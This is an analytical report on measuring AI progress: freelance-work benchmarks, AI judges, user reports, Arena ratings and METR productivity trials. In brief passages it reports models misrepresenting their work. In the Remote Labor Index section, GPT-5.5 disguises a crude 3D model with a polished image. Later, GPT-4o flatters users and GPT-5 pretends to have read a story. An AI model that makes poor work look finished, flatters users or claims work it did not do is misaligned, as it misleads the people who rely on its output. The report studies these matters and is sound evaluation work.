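The newest models may still be better at this work than the previous ones. A pass mark of 100% misses partial gains, since a model that rose from 65% to 95% of the requirements would still fail. The rounds were also close together. Epoch AI's *Kelly Hong*, a profile of the lead researcher, dates the reports to October 8 and November 17, and the ECI trend line rises by about a point and a half in those 40 days.

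Epoch AI's choice of tasks also hides some progress. Before the October round, it dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the task had been kept, given full marks and weighted the same as the others, the leaders' average would have been about 68%. When a test drops the tasks that models have mastered, scores can stay low for years even as models take over more of the work.

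The standard is also specific to one small organisation. Another employer might accept a chart that Epoch AI's designers would redo, or its work might depend on colleagues in ways that a self-contained assignment does not.

### Tests built from paid work

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) covers a wider range of work. It contains 240 projects that freelancers were paid to complete, including 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, developed it with Scale AI. Human judges compare an AI model's work with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the model's work to be at least as good.

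When the index came out, the best agent managed 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published less than eight months later, gives these results:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

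GPT-5.2 matched the experts on GDPval. Two tests built from professional work can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same model is ready to replace professionals. The tests differ in the kinds of work they cover and in what they require. The RLI includes a lot of design, video and audio work, and a model has to produce the whole package of files that a client ordered.

Chance could easily explain the five-project difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but is unlikely to explain the 18-project difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The overall rise from 2.5% is harder to interpret because the Center for AI Safety tested the three newest models in stronger scaffolds than the older ones had. A second agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. Some of the gain over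 Opus 4.6 must come from this setup. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others. It cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, so it could do about one and a half times as much work within its budget, although the testers chose budgets that most projects would not exhaust.

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. Its AI judge opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the model's work. The researchers adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate for four earlier systems matched the human judges' rate of 3.3%, then applied it to two newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%.

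The automated judge overstated how much Opus 4.8 improved on the earlier systems. Human judges found that Opus 4.8 completed two and a half times as many projects as those systems, while the automated judge found about six times as many. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order (its rank correlation with human judges was 0.90), so checking the rankings alone would have missed the problem. An evaluator who calibrates an automated judge on last year's models and then uses it to measure this year's improvement could overstate the improvement in the same way.

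The Center for AI Safety thinks the automated judge fails because judging the work takes the same skills as doing it. On one architectural project, GPT-5.5 supplied a crude, misshapen 3D model alongside an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at it to see the problem. If newer models are better at making poor work look finished, an automated judge will overrate them more than it overrated their predecessors.

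The RLI's automation rate, like Epoch AI's standard, has a single threshold, so it misses any improvement from useless to nearly acceptable. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and none of the three sample Fable 5 projects that the Center for AI Safety displays would count as finished work. A jeweller might still save hours by starting from the better draft.

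The RLI also doesn't measure speed. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Some customers would value the saved time more than the extra seven points. Every RLI project starts from a written brief, so the index doesn't test whether a model can find out what a vague or undecided client wants.

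One of its results is relevant to METR's time horizons. The freelancers recorded how long each project took them, so the Center for AI Safety could compare project length with the models' success rates, which were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. A model could finish some digital art that takes people hours but fail to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person does quickly. METR's method relies on longer tasks being harder, so a studio or an architect can learn very little from a doubled time horizon in software about what the new model will do for them.

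### Are checkable and open-ended work drifting apart?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it a transformative technology, but they complain that most evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research comes from tasks that are easy to verify.

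Kapoor and colleagues' main evidence is their own experiment, described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down the questions those papers set out to answer. Agents built on leading models then got thousands of dollars' worth of credits to investigate the same questions. They report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

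Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found something similar in a narrower test. They asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. After experiments using thousands of dollars of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

Both experiments show a wide gap, and so does Epoch AI's test. But each experiment is a first measurement and would have to be repeated to show whether the gap is growing.

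The RLI offers a better check, because several generations of models have taken it and no program can mark its projects reliably. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also have published scores on two programming tests that a computer marks. Measured in log-odds, the step from the older model to the newer one looks like this:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 69.2% | 80.3% | 0.60 |
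| Remote Labor Index | 8.3% | 15.8% | 0.73 |
| FrontierCode | 13.4% | 29.3% | 0.99 |

The gain on freelance work falls between the gains on the two programming tests. Log-odds from different tests are only roughly comparable, because some tests have steeper slopes than others, and the larger budget may also have helped Fable 5 on the RLI. Still, if progress on freelance work and programming tests were diverging fast, we would expect the gain on the RLI to be clearly smaller than both programming gains, and the results don't show that.

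In a second comparison over several model generations, by METR's maintainers, the share of test-passing code that was usable stayed about the same. On METR's later judgement tasks, models went from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year. That also suggests real improvement, though nobody can say whether it was slower than the improvement in programming.

Kapoor and colleagues could fairly reply that none of this is open-ended in their sense. A freelance project has a brief and can be compared with a professional's finished version, and a bug report describes what is wrong. Researchers have to decide which idea to pursue, recognise a dead end and go back. At Epoch AI, the tasks closest to this are designing experiments and interpreting the results, and the leading models fell short on these, among others.

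Progress on some long but checkable tasks has been quick. Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, was at first almost too hard for the best models. Half a year later, according to Mantell and Stewart, they were winning more than nine games in ten at its basic difficulty. The game demands long plans and the use of a screen, both supposed weaknesses of AI, but every game ends in a clear win or loss. That fits the view that ease of checking matters more than length. How capable a model looks also depends heavily on the difficulty a tester chooses. At the highest difficulty, the best model wins 20% of its games, while top human players win about 85%.

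The evidence so far supports the claim that the chasm exists, but not that it is growing. To show that it is growing, testers would have to give an old and a new model the same open-ended assignments under the same budget, and have human judges rate the work without knowing which model did it. They would then have to compare the new model's gain over the old one with its gain on checkable tasks. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research experiment regularly as models and scaffolds improve. If they include the older models each time, they will be able to test their claim.

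## What users' reports can and cannot show

Users give AI models far more open-ended work than Epoch AI or METR could grade, and many of them tell other people how it went. A user's report is an account of a model by somebody who used it for their own purposes, such as a post, a survey answer, a testimonial or a complaint to the developer. These reports cover work that no benchmark includes. But nobody controls which tasks the users tried or what they compared the model with, and most users never report anything.

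### Who posts and who answers

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) draws on 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI, written between October 2022 and December 2025. A language model sorted the posts that discussed only one AI system by attitude, and 38% were negative, 20% positive and the rest neutral. These figures can't show whether unhappy users outnumber happy ones, because someone whose model has just failed has more reason to post. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also expect Reddit's users to be more technical than most and quicker to adopt new tools. The results also depend on the forum, as 37% of posts about Anthropic's models were negative in forums devoted to Claude, compared with 29% elsewhere.

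Posts under a campaign's hashtag are a narrower sample. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts on X from people who wanted OpenAI to bring back an older model, GPT-4o. They came from only 381 accounts, an average of about four posts each.

Survey researchers can at least ask everyone the same question, but they can count only the people who reply. Roughly 2% of the people METR emailed about its 2026 survey of AI users answered.

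A testimonial describes one person's experience, and that person is often well known. In a post that Willison (2025) reprinted, Boris Cherny wrote that Claude Code and Opus 4.5 had written every line of the 259 code changes he had made in 30 days. Cherny created Claude Code, so he has an interest in its reputation. According to *Claude Code #4*, the researcher Andrej Karpathy went from writing 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 to leaving 80% of it to AI agents in December. Accounts like these can be precise and true, but they spread because they are striking, and programmers whose habits didn't change that December had little reason to post about it.

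### What programmers believed and what the clock showed

The main evidence on how far to trust self-reports is a trial from early 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. When they used AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Those models are long out of date, so the trial is weak evidence of how much AI helps programmers now, but its findings about people's beliefs are less dated.

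Each programmer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. The programmers recorded their screens as they worked and reported their hours. Becker and colleagues compared 136 tasks where AI was allowed with 110 where it was not, and adjusted for how hard the programmers had expected the tasks to be.

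Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

These programmers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. But they got the direction of AI's effect wrong. Economists and machine learning researchers who had read a description of the study made the same mistake, predicting time savings of nearly 40%.

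The obvious explanation for the programmers' mistake is that they expected AI to help. Their estimate afterwards was very close to their forecast. That expectation may also have caused part of the slowdown. The programmers could put AI aside whenever it got in the way, but they had no reason to do so if they thought it was helping. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Some said that AI made the work easier, and they may have mistaken ease for speed, though Becker and colleagues could not establish that this mattered. The novelty of the tools explains less, because most of the programmers had already used language models for tens or hundreds of hours, and AI slowed those who knew Cursor about as much as the others.

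A user can also overlook extra work that AI creates for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes a 2025 survey in which most developers felt that AI helped them. Records of the same developers' work showed that reviewing their code took much longer than before.

The trial compared AI with no AI, not a new model with an old one. If users overrate every model by the same proportion, their comparisons between models could still be right. But they probably overrate a new model more, at least at first, because its launch generates excitement and they have had months to learn the old model's faults.

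### Three times the speed, twice the value

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, students and company founders. It asked how much faster AI tools made them and, in three different ways, how much more valuable the tools made their work. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on how the question was asked.

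A user can honestly report a much larger gain in speed than in value. Suppose a researcher uses AI to do her usual 40 hours of work in 30 hours, then spends the other ten on interactive charts that would have taken 80 hours by hand. Without AI, the whole week's output would have taken 120 hours, so she is three times as fast. But if the charts are worth only as much to her project as ten hours of her usual work, her week produces the value of 50 hours of that work instead of 40, or 1.25 times as much. People do more of the tasks that AI speeds up, and many of those tasks were not worth the time before. METR therefore expects answers about speed to overstate the change in value.

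METR is wary of the value figures too. Two of its survey questions should have produced nearly the same answers but did not. Its own staff, who know the result of the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and is confident that both overstated the gain. Two others described work that METR doubts AI agents can do. A fifth did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, although METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The last two gave too little detail to judge. Even so, METR thinks average gains as high as the survey's are plausible.

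The median respondent to the survey also put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and two times for March 2026. If both figures are right, a year of new models and products made AI-assisted work about 50% more valuable. Respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, though METR notes that it agrees with earlier surveys. The answers don't show how much each of the dozen or so models and tools that people adopted that year contributed to the gain.

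Users can also miss an improvement because they change the tasks they give the model. A programmer whose old model succeeded at seven jobs in ten will give a better model harder jobs. If it succeeds at seven in ten of those, the programmer still spends the same share of the day on failures and may well say nothing has changed. Some programmers in a later trial told METR (2026) that they had begun to attempt different kinds of tasks once they had AI agents.

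### The model and everything around it

People use a model inside a product that has prices, limits and outages, and their verdict covers all of these. Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared Reddit posts about each company's models in equal periods before and after 35 releases. For five of the releases, the shares of positive and negative posts changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Release | Positive posts | Negative posts | Main subjects of the change |
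|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 | Programming with Claude Code |
| Claude 4.1 | −0.5 | +6.4 | A fault in late August, new usage limits |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 | Worse answers, loss of older models |
| GPT-5.1 | +3.1 | −4.3 | Fewer complaints about GPT-5's launch |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 | Errors and outages, censorship |

DeepSeek R1 had the worst reception of the five, although many users admired its engineering. The number of posts about DeepSeek's models rose from 119 to 2,253, and a large share of the newcomers got error messages because the company's servers could not keep up. Claude 4 had the best reception, but Anthropic opened Claude Code to everyone at the same time. In samples of 100 posts, mentions of Claude Code rose from 13 before the release to 64 after it, so the posts can't show how much of the praise was for the model itself.

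Users may also judge a new model by what they expected of it. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, it demonstrated live conversation by voice and video, which most users could not yet try. The share of posts complaining of a gap between promise and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest rise of any subject in the study. These users were comparing GPT-4o with its demonstration instead of with GPT-4.

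Other reports are reactions to a model's manner. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter people so heavily that many called it unusable, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). Four months later, many people complained that GPT-5 lacked GPT-4o's warmth. Such a change can ruin a product for someone, but it reveals very little about which problems the model can solve.

### Faults that users noticed and tests missed

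Users have nevertheless noticed problems that a developer's tests missed. In August 2025, people began to complain that Claude had got worse, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* later confirmed it.

The first fault began on August 5 and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests until August 29, when a routine load-balancing change by Anthropic made it worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Users sent to such a server tended to stay on it, so some got one bad answer after another while their colleagues saw nothing wrong. A second fault, which began on August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious errors into code. The third, which began around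 the same time, could make the system discard the most likely next word.

Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up what users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A test that scores only the finished work may show no change, while a user watching Claude work sees the mistakes. Anthropic also admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations, and its privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong. Users' complaints supplied some of the missing evidence. Anthropic had found the third fault in one model, Haiku 3.5, and also undid the change for Opus 3 after noticing user reports consistent with the same fault.

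Users were less reliable about the cause. Some already suspected that Anthropic would weaken its models on purpose. When Opus 4.1 came out, one Reddit user advised others to save everything so they would have proof when the company quietly made it worse. Anthropic denies ever lowering quality because of demand, and the faults it describes are enough to explain contradictory reports.

Anthropic took most of August to open an investigation because the first complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. People complain that almost every popular model has got worse, so a real decline is hard to detect from users' reports. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found such complaints about Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3 too. A complaint deserves more weight when the number of similar ones rises suddenly, or when users who don't know each other describe the same odd symptom.

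A similar case followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the product:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen.
- On March 26, it began to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug then repeated this at every turn, so Claude lost track of why it had done things.
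- On April 16, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and, in most cases, no more than 100 in a final answer.

The bug of March 26 is the best evidence that users can notice a real decline. Anthropic had explained the lower effort setting inside the product, so people who then found Claude Code less intelligent may have been influenced by the notice. But Anthropic didn't know about the bug, so no notice could have influenced the users who described forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Others reported that they were reaching their usage limits too soon, and Anthropic believes that the same bug was responsible. The bug had got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, and engineers needed more than a week to find it.

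The changes affected Claude Code and two related products. Software that called Opus 4.6 directly through Anthropic's programming interface worked as before, so anyone who concluded that the model itself had got worse would have been mistaken.

It is harder to establish how much worse the product became. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted an executive at the chipmaker AMD who called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's tests had shown only slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, and the limit on words lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. But those results don't include the effect of the bug, which Anthropic's tests had missed.

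### The reception of GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT for most users. GPT-5 scored above both o3 and GPT-4.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it had the worst reception on Reddit of any major OpenAI release since GPT-4.

In ChatGPT, the name "GPT-5" covered several models, and a router chose which one answered each question. The router broke down for part of launch day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post reprinted by Willison (2025) that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. Even when the router worked, people could get very different models. Willison also quotes Ethan Mollick, who noted that GPT-5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index at high reasoning effort but below the older GPT-4.1 at minimal effort. A user could therefore be right that their answers had got worse, even though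 the best version of GPT-5 was better than anything OpenAI had offered before.

Observers at the time disagreed about what had caused the anger. The title of an article by Goldman (2025), *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, gives one answer. Willison, reading the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, thought the biggest single complaint was the loss of GPT-4o. Rahimzadeh and colleagues later counted the subjects of posts from about six weeks before and after the release. These rose most:

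| Subject, as the researchers labelled it | Rise in share of posts, in points |
|---|---|
| Performance decline perception | 9.3 |
| Hype vs performance disappointment | 8.8 |
| Version downgrade expectation | 7.4 |
| Feature removal frustration | 6.8 |
| Inconsistent behavior frustration | 5.9 |

By this count, more of the new complaints concerned GPT-5's performance than what OpenAI had taken away. But one post can fall under several headings, and "performance" includes different kinds of complaint. One writer complained that GPT-5 had twice made things up in a single session and pretended to have read a story. Somebody could check that complaint about capability by giving both models the same story. Other writers said that GPT-5's prose had no soul, which is a complaint about manner. Others complained of inconsistent behaviour, which either the model or the router could have caused.

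Among the posts that Lai studied, about 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described work that depended on it, and some did both. Because the hashtag was a demand for GPT-4o's return, these shares don't measure how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's users. But they show that many of the protesters were not judging GPT-5's ability. "I don't care if your new model is smarter," one wrote. Others objected to having no choice. Of the 31 posts that described the change in words such as "forced", about half also mentioned users' rights, compared with 15% of the posts with little or no such language.

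OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days and finally retired it on February 13, 2026. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that some people had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested a complaint from these protests, that the newer models had lost their empathy. They ran three OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations about problems such as grief and self-harm, five times each. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but gave somewhat less cautious advice.

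Keeman and Keeman's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that users mistook a change in how the models handle risk for a loss of empathy. They tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-5 that people were complaining about. An AI judge from their own company's product scored the models, and every model got close to nine out of ten, which left little room for a difference to show. Users may also have missed GPT-4o's humour or its memory of past conversations, which the test did not cover.

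Opinion on Reddit then improved with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, although Epoch AI's estimate for that model is about the same as for GPT-5. Opinion and the index changed differently in both releases.

### What a report can establish

One good report is enough to show that something can happen. If a user asks a question in English and finds Thai characters in the answer, a fault exists, even if that user is not typical. A single report can also show that a model succeeded at something new. A Reddit user described using Claude Code to build a software kit with 216 operations from a 20,000-line specification, and said they would have turned the job down a year earlier. This is useful evidence of a capability gain because the user is comparing finishing a job with not attempting it, and doesn't have to estimate a percentage.

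It is still incomplete, because the user had not tried the job with an older model, which might have managed it in the same product. To credit the new model, someone would have to run both models in Claude Code on the same specification and check that the finished kit works. Users who keep a few jobs their old model failed at can do this on the day a new one comes out. A few such results from different people would be more informative than thousands of posts about how the model feels to use.

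Reports are much worse at showing how common a problem is. Nobody outside Anthropic could have worked out from complaints that the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4's requests in its worst hour. Reports are worst at showing how many times better a model is. To judge how much a model helps, users have to imagine how the same work would have gone without it, and the programmers in METR's trial could not tell whether AI had made them faster or slower. Judging whether a new model is twice as good as the last one is harder still, because users probably tried the two models months apart, on different work, and knew which was which.

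## Blind votes and randomised comparisons of models

Users can compare two models more fairly if they see both models' answers to the same request without knowing which model wrote which answer. On Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. By November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) had counted 9.2 million votes on 427 models in its main text ranking. Visitors write the requests themselves, so there is no fixed list of questions for a developer to leak or a model to memorise.

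### How votes become ratings

Arena can't rank models simply by how often they win, because a model that met weak opponents would come out too high. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used for sports and games, which gives every model a rating R and predicts the result of any pairing:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A computer searches for the ratings that best explain all the votes. Only the gap between two ratings matters. A gap of zero means each model wins half the time, and every 400 points of gap multiplies the higher-rated model's odds of winning by ten. A model that is 400 points ahead should therefore win ten votes out of eleven.

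The leading models are much closer than that. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and OpenAI's had 1,481. The exponent is (1,481 − 1,503)/400 = −0.055, and 10^−0.055 is 0.88, so Anthropic's model should win 1/1.88 of the votes, or about 53%. If Arena used only direct votes between those two models, it would need about a thousand to show that such a lead was not luck. For a one-point lead, it would need more than 400,000.

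Anthropic's model was Claude Opus 4.6, which still had 1,503 points in November. The last column uses the formula to predict how each model would do against it:

| Model | Rating, November 22, 2026 | Expected share of votes against Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | 53.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 52.4% |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1,512 | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 50.6% |
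| Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 | 50.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,502 | 49.9% |
| Granite 4.1 8B (IBM) | 1,305 | 24.2% |

By this measure, after eight months of progress across the whole industry, the best new model got 53% of the votes against the best old one. No OpenAI model was in the top 15, although GPT-6 Astra had taken the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that Astra joined the text ranking in September.

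### What a voter can judge

The kinds of requests people make help explain the small gaps. Arena describes its text ranking as a test of "everyday chat", and an older or smaller model is good enough for many everyday requests. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model, should still win about a quarter of its votes against Opus 4.6.

Suppose a new model gives a correct answer to 10% of requests where the old one makes a mistake, and the two are equally good on the rest. If voters always noticed the mistake, the new model would win 55% of the votes, a lead of 35 rating points. If they noticed it half the time, the new model would win 52.5%, a lead of only 17 points. Arena stops separating models when voters can't tell which answer is right, even though its ratings have no ceiling, unlike ordinary benchmark scores, which stop at 100%.

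Voters can easily tell whether an answer is clear, pleasant and on the subject, but they are less likely to check a legal citation or run a long program before they vote. Picking the better of two chat answers also does not test whether a model can work alone for hours. Choosing harder subjects does not necessarily widen the gaps between models' scores. For example, Arena put Gemini 4 Carbon one point ahead of the next model on requests about software and IT, which had drawn 3.1 million votes.

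Longer answers with headings and lists can look more thorough than they are. Arena corrects for this with a method called style control, which estimates how much the length and formatting of answers affect votes and removes that effect from the ratings. The March figures from Stanford HAI include this correction. It can't be perfect, because answers are sometimes longer for good reasons and it leaves out other parts of style, such as flattery and humour.

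In May 2026, Arena corrected two more biases in the votes it collects by turning some ordinary chats into comparisons. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies in the conversation.

Votes can also rank an older model above a newer one. In November, Arena ranked a March 2025 version of GPT-4o 101st and GPT-5 at high effort 113th, although GPT-5 was well ahead of OpenAI's earlier models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models at those ranks may be only a few points apart. Voters didn't know which model they were reading, so loyalty to the GPT-4o name can't explain the order, but a preference for how it writes could. Many of the people who protested against its removal said they liked its writing.

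In June 2026, Arena added a ranking for agents that relies less on opinions. It records what people do while an agent works for them, such as downloading the files it made, asking it to try again or correcting it. The ranking covers longer work, but it needs careful scoring. Until September, one score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. A model that got everything right the first time got no credit, so the score understated the improvement in the newest models, which need fewer corrections. Arena now scores every reply it can judge. In October, it fixed a similar fault in its score for command-line work, which had given no credit to models that made no errors.

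### Private testing and Llama 4

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million Arena votes and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish the rating of only one. During the study period, Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, as the paper discloses.

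Picking the highest of many ratings produces a gain even when every version is equally good. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points. With margins that wide, the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points above its true rating, nearly as much as Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in March 2026.

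Companies test versions that really differ, so they can gain more. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release, were 38 points apart. Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage of testing several versions, but report it as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. These figures can't both be right, because testing more versions can only raise the expected top score, so the experiments with real votes are better evidence.

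Llama 4 made the problem well known. In April 2025, Meta advertised it with a high Arena rating earned by an experimental version tuned for conversation, not by the model people could download. Critics accused Meta of using special versions to climb the ranking and of training on test questions, and Stanford HAI notes that Meta disputed this. In November 2026, the downloadable model, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked 260th on Arena. A low rank is normal for an old model, but Maverick was also eight places below Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released the year before. The advertised rating suggested a large gain that Arena's voters did not find in the released model.

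Arena rejected much of the criticism. It replied that the simulation was flawed and that it publishes a rating only for the version a company releases. That rule addresses the problem in Meta's announcement, where the rating came from a different version than the one released to the public. But a company can still test 27 versions and release the one with the luckiest score. The effect of luck should fade as the released version collects new votes, provided they outweigh the old ones. Any remaining advantage reflects a real preference among voters, but a company can find a version that voters prefer without making its model more capable.

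Training on Arena's data can have the same effect. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's comparisons. They also trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that resembles Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but improved its results on other tests only a little. A company with more of this data could therefore release a model that improves greatly on its predecessor on Arena but hardly at all on other tests.

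Comparisons across several generations are also less reliable because Arena stops showing most old models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost disappeared without an announcement. Voters then never compare a new model directly with its distant predecessor. Arena has to infer the gap through a chain of other models, on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, A would beat C. People's requests also change over the years, so votes at the two ends of the chain may concern different work.

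### Programmers who won't work without AI

A vote records which answer somebody preferred, not whether it helped them get anything done. Researchers can measure whether a tool helps by running a randomised trial, in which chance decides who uses which tool, or which tasks they use it for. The groups then differ only by luck and by the tool, so a difference in results too large to be explained by luck must come from the tool. Researchers call the tool's effect uplift.

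METR's trial of early 2025 compared programmers' work with and without AI. METR started a second trial that August with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers took part and 47 new ones joined them, with more than 800 tasks in all. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published these estimates:

| Programmers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
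|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR still believes that AI was speeding programmers up by early 2026, and that the trial probably understates by how much, because many people were no longer willing to work without it. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so people gave up less money by refusing.

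Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the result. Suppose a programmer has nine two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 10% each, and one 20-hour task that AI shortens to two hours. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 18.2 hours with it, a saving of 52%. If the programmer keeps the long task out of the trial, the researchers will find a saving of 10%.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate the size of this bias from METR's published data. Across all the programmers, AI saved 6% of the time. It saved 12% on tasks where they had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and half the programmers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those in the data that gained most. This raised the estimated overall saving to about 20%. TFD presents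 the figure as a rough illustration, not a best guess. It could still be too low, because a task that AI shortens from 20 hours to two has no close equivalent among the tasks people were willing to submit.

METR names other difficulties it considers less serious. Programmers who ran an agent often did something else while they waited, so they could not say how long a task had taken. Some also produced work of a different quality when they used AI.

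Between the two trials, the effect of AI on the returning programmers went from 19% more time to 18% less, which would mean that AI-assisted work had become about 1.45 times as fast relative to work without AI. That difference doesn't measure progress in AI alone, because the pay, the choice of tasks and the set of participants changed along with the models. Trials of the same thing can also disagree for reasons nobody has identified. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* reanalyses the first trial on the assumption that results vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, a repeat with the same models could have found anything from 55% less time to 193% more.

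### One model against the next

People who refuse to work without AI may be willing to work with the previous model. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes giving some people the current model and others its successor, and timing both groups on the same tasks. Researchers can write new tasks whenever they need them, because the comparison doesn't depend on old records of how long people took without AI.

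In a small pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model to a particular use.) People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

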